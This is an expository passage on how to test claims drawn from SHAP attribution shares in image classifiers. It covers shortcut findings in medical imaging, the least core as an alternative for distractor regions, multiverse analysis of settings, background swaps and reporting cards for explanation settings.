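The SHAP maps partly agreed with the test. When Sourget and colleagues explained the score for an enlarged heart, SHAP marked the pacemaker in an image that contained one and the heart in an image without one. Pacemakers are more common in patients with an enlarged heart but do not cause it. In images without lungs, SHAP marked areas at the edge of the picture for no obvious medical reason. These are single examples, so they can't show how common either pattern is.

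The results for glaucoma, an eye disease, looked more reassuring. Doctors diagnose it partly from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The AUCs below are for networks trained and tested on the same version of the images.

| Version of the image | AUC |
|---|---|
| Optic disc alone | 0.78 |
| Full image | 0.68 |
| Rectangle around the disc alone | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
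| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

The networks did best with the disc alone and were close to guessing without it. SHAP marked both the disc and the edge of the eye, where the images from the three cameras differ. Someone who judged the networks by the attribution on the disc would probably have approved them.

Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the cut-out around the disc in one group of patients at a time. When they did this for glaucoma patients, the network trained on discs alone reached an AUC of 1.0 at the smallest enlargement, so it was evidently using the size of the disc, or of the visible area, as a sign of disease. Doctors compare the disc with the cup, a hollow inside it, because disc size alone does not indicate glaucoma. Disc size also varies between populations, so a network that uses it could misdiagnose people from groups that are rare in its training data.

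The test exposes a fault that cannot be detected from any region's share of attribution. If all the attribution fell on the disc, the share would be 100% whether a network measured the cup or only the disc. SHAP values for separate parts of the disc might help distinguish the two, but the disc's edge matters to both measurements. The test does not prove that the network trained on full images uses disc size, because that network never had a cut-out to measure.

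### Credit for something that lowers the score

The surroundings can also receive positive attribution even though they lower the score of the picture being explained. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, call a region $D$ a contextual distractor if adding it to the rest of the picture reduces the score of the class:

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus D)\le-\gamma,\qquad\gamma>0.$$

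The same region may raise the score when most of the picture is hidden. Since SHAP averages over all coalitions, the gains can outweigh the loss. Suppose a picture consists of the two halves of a cat and a red marker, and a classifier gives these scores for "cat":

| Visible parts of the cat | Without the marker | With the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither half | 0 | 2 |
| Either half | 4 | 6 |
| Both halves | 10 | 9 |

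The marker adds 2, 2 or −1, depending on how much of the cat is visible. Its Shapley value is the average of the three, +1, which is 11% of the total of 9. Yet the classifier would be more confident about this picture without the marker.

Nagarajan and colleagues propose the least core, another solution from game theory that divides the full score among the parts. A coalition's shortfall is the amount by which its combined credit falls below the score it achieves by itself, and the least core minimizes the largest shortfall. In the example, the cat scores 10 without the marker and the marker scores 2 without the cat, but only 9 points are available. The best division leaves each 1.5 short, so the cat gets 8.5 and the marker 0.5.

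Their proof that the two methods can differ rests on an upper limit for $x(D)$, the credit that the least core gives the distractor. If $\varepsilon^*$ is the largest shortfall in the least core, then

$$x(D)\le\big[v(N)-v(N\setminus D)\big]+\varepsilon^*.$$

The bracket is the distractor's effect when it is added to the otherwise complete picture, and this effect is negative by definition. For the cat, the limit is $-1+1.5=0.5$, which equals the marker's value. The Shapley value, which has no such limit, is 1 here. The limit is less useful when $\varepsilon^*$ is large, because it may then be higher than the Shapley value.

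To test the idea, the researchers trained networks on pictures of dogs, cats and birds, with a red marker on every dog, 30% of the cats and no birds. They selected correctly classified cat pictures in which the marker raised the cat score when the other visible patches gave little evidence of a cat, but lowered it when those patches gave strong evidence. For ResNet-50, the average value of a marker patch was 0.220 under Shapley and 0.041 under the least core. For a vision transformer, it was 0.419 under Shapley and −0.221 under the least core.

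They found similar cases in ordinary photographs. In one photograph of a stove, adding the fire when most of the picture was already visible lowered the stove score from 9.00 to 7.80, yet the fire still received a credit of 3.60 from Shapley and 0.85 from the least core. Across 354 such regions for ResNet-50, the average credits were 2.34 from Shapley and 1.26 from the least core. Shapley gave more credit than the least core to 82.5% of these regions but to only 33.1% of randomly placed control regions, so Shapley does not simply give more credit to every region that affects the prediction.

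The researchers chose the photographs because they contained this kind of region, and they say the results do not describe ImageNet pictures in general. Their selection also favours positive Shapley values, because a region had to help, on average, in the 70% of sampled contexts with the lowest scores and hurt only in the remaining 30%.

The proof's guarantee also does not carry over to the sampled results in the experiments. The proof relies on the shortfall of one coalition, the whole picture without the distractor. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers used random coalitions that included each patch with a probability of one half, and added only the empty and the full picture. With 49 patches, each random draw has about a 1 in 563 trillion chance of producing the coalition used in the proof. The least core gave the distractors in the photographs less credit than Shapley did,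 but its average for them was still positive.

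## How can a conclusion from region shares be tested?

A test needs a specific claim, because changing the settings may overturn one claim but not another. People draw three kinds of conclusion from region shares.

| Claim | Example | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| A level | "Most of the attribution is on the sign" | Different reference data, fill, units, mask or formula |
| A comparison | "Classifier A puts more attribution on the sign than classifier B" | A setting that affects the two models differently, or chance in training |
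| Reliance | "The classifier would recognise the sign anywhere" | The score dropping when the real surroundings change |

Researchers should write down the claim, and the result that would refute it, before they calculate any shares. For example, a share below 50% under any setting they consider justified would refute the claim that a region receives "most of the attribution".

### The four-evaluation test

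Testing a level takes the least computation when the object $O$ and the surroundings $B$ are the only players. This also avoids the assumption that pixel values add up to a region's contribution. In the invented traffic-sign picture, with a blur as the fill, the classifier scores 0.1 with neither visible, 0.7 with only the object, 0.4 with only the surroundings and 0.9 with both. As before, the object gets 0.55 and the surroundings 0.25, so the object's share is 68.75%.

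Suppose a second fill uses patches from real street photographs, some of which contain the same sign, and the four scores become 0.3, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. Then

$$\phi_O=\tfrac12\big[(0.7-0.3)+(0.9-0.6)\big]=0.35,\qquad \phi_B=\tfrac12\big[(0.6-0.3)+(0.9-0.7)\big]=0.25,$$

and the object's share is 0.35/0.60, or 58.3%.

The claim that more than half of the attribution is on the sign holds with both fills, but the claim that two thirds is on the sign does not.

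The reason is easier to see if we rearrange the formula:

$$\text{share}(O)=\frac12+\frac{v(O)-v(B)}{2\,[v(N)-v(\varnothing)]}.$$

If the full picture scores higher than the empty one, the object gets more than half of the attribution if and only if the object alone scores higher than the surroundings alone. The exact percentage also depends on the score of the empty picture, which is unlike anything the classifier will be given in use. A claim that the object gets most of the attribution is therefore easier to defend than a claim about its exact percentage.

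The test takes four runs of the model with a constant colour or a blur, and 301 with patches from 100 photographs, because each of the three incomplete pictures then requires an average over all the photographs.

The same scores can be used to measure how the two regions interact. *SHAPE* (2022), which compares whole types of input instead of parts of a picture, measures cooperation between two of them as $v(N)-v(O)-v(B)+v(\varnothing)$. For the sign and its surroundings, this value is −0.1 under both fills, so their contributions partly overlap. With the earlier grey fill, where the surroundings alone scored 0.2, it was +0.1, so the two regions together added more to the score than the sum of what each added alone.

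A share hides this. The object gets 50% in all three of these cases:

| Neither | Object alone | Surroundings alone | Both | Loss if the surroundings go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing the surroundings ruins the prediction in the second row and makes no difference in the third. Researchers who use this test should publish the four scores as well as the share.

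### A table of settings

Comparing two fills helps, but the other choices matter too. Social scientists address such problems with multiverse analysis, repeating an analysis under every defensible combination of choices. In *Multicurious*, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to pick the quantity of interest, list the defensible options at each step, discard combinations that don't make sense together, and register the list before computing anything. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) also require that the settings not be redundant.

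For the traffic sign, the list might look like this:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Reference data and fill | The average colour of the training data; patches from random training photographs; patches from photographs of the same type of road |
| Units | A 7-by-7 grid; segments that follow colour |
| Formula | Signed values; absolute values |
| Mask margin | 0, 2 or 5 pixels |

This gives 36 shares per picture but needs only six SHAP runs, because the formula and the mask are applied after SHAP has finished. Reference data and fill are in one row because some combinations of the two don't exist. In the four-evaluation test, the mask defines the players, so each new margin requires new scores for the object alone and the surroundings alone.

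The results should include the share under a main setting chosen in advance, the lowest and highest shares, and the settings that produced them. Changing one choice at a time from the main setting shows which choice matters most, but can miss the joint effect of two choices. The fraction of settings that support a claim is not the probability that the claim is true, because adding four more shades of grey could raise that fraction without adding evidence.

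A comparison between models needs a different check. Suppose three classifiers have these shares on the sign:

| Fill | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 81% | 72% | 76% |
| Blur | 69% | 60% | 73% |
| Real patches | 58% | 50% | 55% |

The ranges for A and B overlap, but A is ahead by eight or nine points in every row, so their order doesn't depend on the fill. The order of A and C does depend on it, because C is ahead with the blur. Researchers should therefore compare models within each setting and count how often the order reverses, using the same units and reference records for every model.

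### Why an average of all the settings can mislead

The mean of such a table can be misleading, as Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) explain in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*. Five choices between two options produce 32 combinations. If only one option is justified for each choice, only one combination, about 3% of the total, is sound. With three options per choice, the figure is 0.4%. If the sound combination gives the sign a share of 60% and the other 31 give 90%, the mean is 89% and the median is 90%. Averaging does not cancel the errors because they are all in the same direction.

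One of their examples is a study of teenagers' well-being that used more than 15,000 shortened versions of questionnaires. They put the reliability of one full 25-question questionnaire at about 0.80, and the reliability of a single question from it at about 0.14. A table of region shares would also be unreliable if many of its rows came from SHAP runs with too few coalitions, because noise in those runs pulls absolute shares towards the fraction of the picture that the region covers.

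Del Giudice and Gangestad sort choices by whether there is a reason to prefer one option. If the options are equivalent, such as two random samples from the same reference photographs, averaging is fine. If one is clearly worse, such as a bounding box when an exact outline is available, it should be left out. If nobody knows which is better, as is often the case with a blur and real patches, they recommend treating the analysis as exploratory, which for a region share means showing the result for each option separately.

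Some options measure different things, and their shares shouldn't be averaged even if both options are sound. Marginal fill measures what the classifier uses, while conditional fill also gives credit to scenery that merely predicts the sign, so the mean of the two shares measures neither.

### Separating the sources of chance

Even with fixed settings, a share depends on which pictures are in the test set, on SHAP's random samples and on the training run. Each needs its own kind of repetition:

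- For the pictures, draw new samples from the test set with replacement and recalculate the average share each time (a bootstrap). To compare two classifiers, use the same pictures for both and resample the differences.
- For the estimation, keep the network and rerun SHAP with new coalitions and, if it uses a random reference sample, new reference data.
- For the training, retrain the network several times and calculate the average share for each version.

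Suppose the average shares of networks trained in the same way have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two single networks then has a standard deviation of $1.5\sqrt2$, about 2.1 points, however many pictures the researcher uses. If the researcher instead compares the averages of five networks for each training method, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.9 points. Most of the differences in the traffic-sign study, which compared single networks, were smaller than 2.1 points.

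Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of results over repeated runs instead of a single SHAP explanation. Repeated runs can take a long time. One of their runs, with 9,000 borrowers and 1,024 coalitions, took about 24 hours on one graphics card, and five runs took five times as long. A researcher who doesn't have time to repeat the runs on a whole test set can still estimate the variation between them from a random subset of pictures.

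The spread across fills should stay out of these error bars, because nobody drew the fills at random from a population of fills.

A positive SHAP value does not establish statistical significance. *SHAP-XRT* (2022) links each marginal contribution to a test of whether the model's output still depends on a feature once certain other features are present. The size of a contribution alone guarantees that the test can be expected to reject independence only if it exceeds 1 minus the significance level, which is 0.95 at the usual 5% level. The surroundings' contribution of 0.2 when the sign is visible is far below this threshold, although the test might still reject independence if run.

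### Comparing rankings across three models

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that compares how three models rank all the regions of an image, rather than interpreting one region's share in isolation. The three are the model under test, a model trained on balanced data and a model that predicts an attribute such as sex. The later audit of bird photographs and chest X-rays uses the same three types of model.

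For every test picture and model, OSCAR averages the attribution in each region and ranks the regions. A region's median rank over all pictures goes into the model's profile. A linear regression on the balanced model's profile then removes what that profile can predict from the other two, leaving the remainders $e_{\text{test}}$ and $e_{\text{attribute}}$. The main result is the correlation between the remainders:

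$$\rho=\text{corr}(e_{\text{test}},\,e_{\text{attribute}}).$$

A high value means that the tested model departs from the balanced one towards the regions that matter for predicting the attribute.

In the first two data sets below, 50 of the tested model's 10,000 training pictures did not fit the link between the label and the attribute. The ranges cover two grids and two sets of segments that follow edges. For the brain scans, the researchers used an anatomical atlas with 95 regions.

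| Data set | Task | Attribute | Network | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | Blond hair | Gender | ResNet50 | 0.96–0.97 |
| CelebA (faces) | Blond hair | Gender | InceptionV3 | 0.85–0.86 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Fluid around the lungs | Sex | ResNet50 | 0.90–0.92 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Fluid around the lungs | Sex | InceptionV3 | 0.76–0.80 |
| ADNI (brain scans) | Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 3D ResNet50 | 0.89 |

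The change in these values when the researchers weakened the shortcut is more informative than the values themselves. As they raised the fraction of training pictures that broke the link, to 10%, 20%, 30% and then 40%, the correlation fell below zero for faces and towards zero for X-rays, and accuracy in the worst-served group rose. By contrast, a simple classifier could predict gender from ResNet50's internal features almost equally well with the most skewed training data (an AUC of 0.982) and with balanced data (0.972). A network can thus contain information about an attribute without relying on it much, and OSCAR detected the difference.

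The correlations barely depend on the partition, but this is limited evidence that they are robust. OSCAR divides the map after the attribution method has finished, so changing the partition is like changing a region mask. The main maps come from Grad-CAM, which for ResNet50 produces only 7 by 7 values for a picture of this size. Any division of such a smooth map into 64 or more regions will look much the same. With SHAP, changing the units would change the players and possibly the values.

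The partition matters more for statistical significance. Achara and colleagues calculate p-values by shuffling the regions at random, which treats neighbouring regions as independent. Neighbouring regions on a smooth map aren't independent, so the p-values are probably too small. They found that grids usually gave smaller p-values than the other partitions, and they recommend reporting both coarse and fine partitions, with an anatomical one where possible.

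OSCAR also has requirements that many audits can't meet. The auditor must suspect a particular attribute, have labels for it and train two more models. The pictures must line up, as cropped faces do, so that a region covers the same feature in each. Since OSCAR uses only ranks, it needs no denominator, but it doesn't measure how much of the attribution a region receives. Results were more stable with Grad-CAM for one network and with LRP, another attribution method, for a second. An auditor should choose the attribution method before seeing the correlations, since picking the more stable one afterwards would make the audit look more reliable than it is.

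Achara and colleagues then checked whether the regions that OSCAR found affect the predictions. They reduced the weight of shortcut regions in the network's last feature layer and increased that of task regions. For ResNet50 on faces, this raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 21% to 75%, whereas using maps with the regions shifted to the wrong places left it at 21% on average. This is good evidence that OSCAR found the right places on the faces. On X-rays, the same procedure raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 26% to 30% for ResNet50 but lowered it from 35% to 33% for InceptionV3, so the evidence there is weak.

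### Changing the surroundings

One can test whether a classifier depends on the surroundings by replacing them and checking whether its output changes. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) does this with the Waterbirds pictures, replacing a land scene with a water scene, or the reverse, while keeping the bird's pixels, position and size the same.

A swap is closely related to the four-evaluation test. If the new scenery comes from the reference photographs, the average score after the swap is $v(O)$, and the loss is $v(N)-v(O)$. This loss is 0.2 in both versions of the worked example. The surroundings' SHAP value is higher, at 0.25, because it averages this loss with their contribution of 0.3 when the sign is missing. The loss of 0.2 is more relevant to someone who wants to know how the classifier will handle signs in new places.

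The result depends on the background that replaces the original. A classifier may still classify images correctly with a random background, which removes a helpful clue, but fail with a background typical of another class, which adds a misleading one.

Swaps also need controls, because any change of photograph can affect the output. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) compares 23,176 composite pictures in which the bird, its position and its size stay fixed. The researchers swapped land for water or the reverse, or one scene for another of the same type, and measured how much the lead of the originally predicted class changed. With three image encoders, swaps between land and water changed the lead 1.67, 1.56 and 1.39 times as much as swaps within a type. Even at the largest ratio, a new scene of the same type caused about three fifths as much change as a scene of the opposite type.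 Without this control, a researcher would have attributed the whole effect to the type of scenery. The researchers add that differences between scenes and traces of the cutting and pasting still limit causal conclusions.

*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) controls for the effect of pasting by putting the object back onto its own background. If the score changes, the pasting caused it. The study also looks for the kind of background that causes the most trouble. Picking the worst of many pairings and measuring its effect on the same data would exaggerate the problem, so the study chooses the pairing with one half of the classifiers and measures its effect with the other half. It also measures the effect on new photographs.

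Editing the background with a generative model may avoid hard edges, but it can also change the object. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), the researchers asked an image editor to darken or brighten the background of animal pictures without changing the fur. Sometimes the editor changed the animal but hardly changed the background, and sometimes it replaced the animal altogether. The researchers switched to ordinary image processing but suspect it also affected the animal in some pictures. Comparing the object's pixels before and after the edit would catch many such failures.

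If a swap disagrees with a SHAP map, the map isn't necessarily wrong, because the two may have replaced the surroundings with different things. *FlyHack* (2026) shows this problem in a network modelled on a map of real neural connections. It used an attribution method to predict the effect of replacing each connection's signal with its average, then compared the predictions with the measured effects. The average rank correlation was 0.87 when the method assumed the same replacement and 0.13 when it assumed a replacement of zero. The study tested connections rather than parts of pictures, but plausibly a fair check of the size of SHAP values also has to use the same fill as SHAP did.

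The result also depends on how strong each change is. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scores networks that outline tissue in microscope images by comparing the effect of blurring the tissue with the effect of changing the background's appearance. A stronger blur would make the tissue seem more important, so the paper interprets its score only relative to the changes it used.

A well-controlled swap is better evidence for a claim about reliance than a share is, because it measures the behaviour that the claim is about. However, its result applies only to the kinds of scenery tested, and it can't show whether the classifier uses the right clue within the object.

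### Publishing the settings

Readers can judge a share only if they know how the researchers obtained it. In *We need to explain our explanations*, Pliatsika proposes that every Shapley explanation come with a "Shapley Card" that lists its settings. The first eight rows below follow her card, filled in for the worked example. A region share also needs the last three rows, because the card covers the SHAP values but not what researchers do with them afterwards.

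| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out whether the classifier relies on the sign |
| Input explained | One traffic-sign picture |
| Model | The trained network and its input format |
| Output explained | The score for the correct class |
| Reference data | 100 random training photographs |
| Players | The sign and its surroundings |
| Fill | Patches drawn without regard to what remains |
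| Estimation | All four coalitions; error from sampling the photographs |
| Region mask | Exact outline, no margin |
| Formula | Signed values |
| Other settings tested | The full table, with the lowest and highest shares |

Pliatsika illustrates the need for the card with 28,000 invented candidates for a television show. A model rejects one woman, and SHAP gives her muscle mass the largest attribution when the reference data is the whole training set. Pliatsika then compares her only with candidates who got a "maybe", and changes the output being explained to whether the answer is "maybe". Muscle mass now contributes nothing, and gender is the main reason. Someone looking for discrimination could reach opposite conclusions from the two explanations. Pliatsika changed both the reference data and the output, so the example can't show which change made the difference, but a card would record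 both.

She also took a network from the SHAP software's documentation and explained its outputs for three handwritten digits twice, each time with a different random set of 100 reference images. The highlighted pixels differed visibly between the two runs. A card that said only "100 random images" would describe both sets, so researchers should also publish the random seed or the list of images. They should also disclose the reference set because an unrepresentative one can mislead an audit.

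A single standard configuration would be simpler and would make results comparable, but Pliatsika points out that it also fixes which question is answered, and that may not be the one the user is asking. Researchers could report one share under standard settings, for comparison with other papers, and another under the settings that suit their question.

Full knowledge of the causes behind the data would help in choosing the fill, as Pliatsika accepts. It would not single out one correct explanation, because somebody would still have to decide whom or what to compare the input with and which output to explain.

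Her position paper doesn't test whether people who receive a card understand explanations better. A card also lists the settings that the researchers used but omits any they tried and dropped. Researchers can fix this by registering the table of settings in advance, so that readers can check that every planned row is there.
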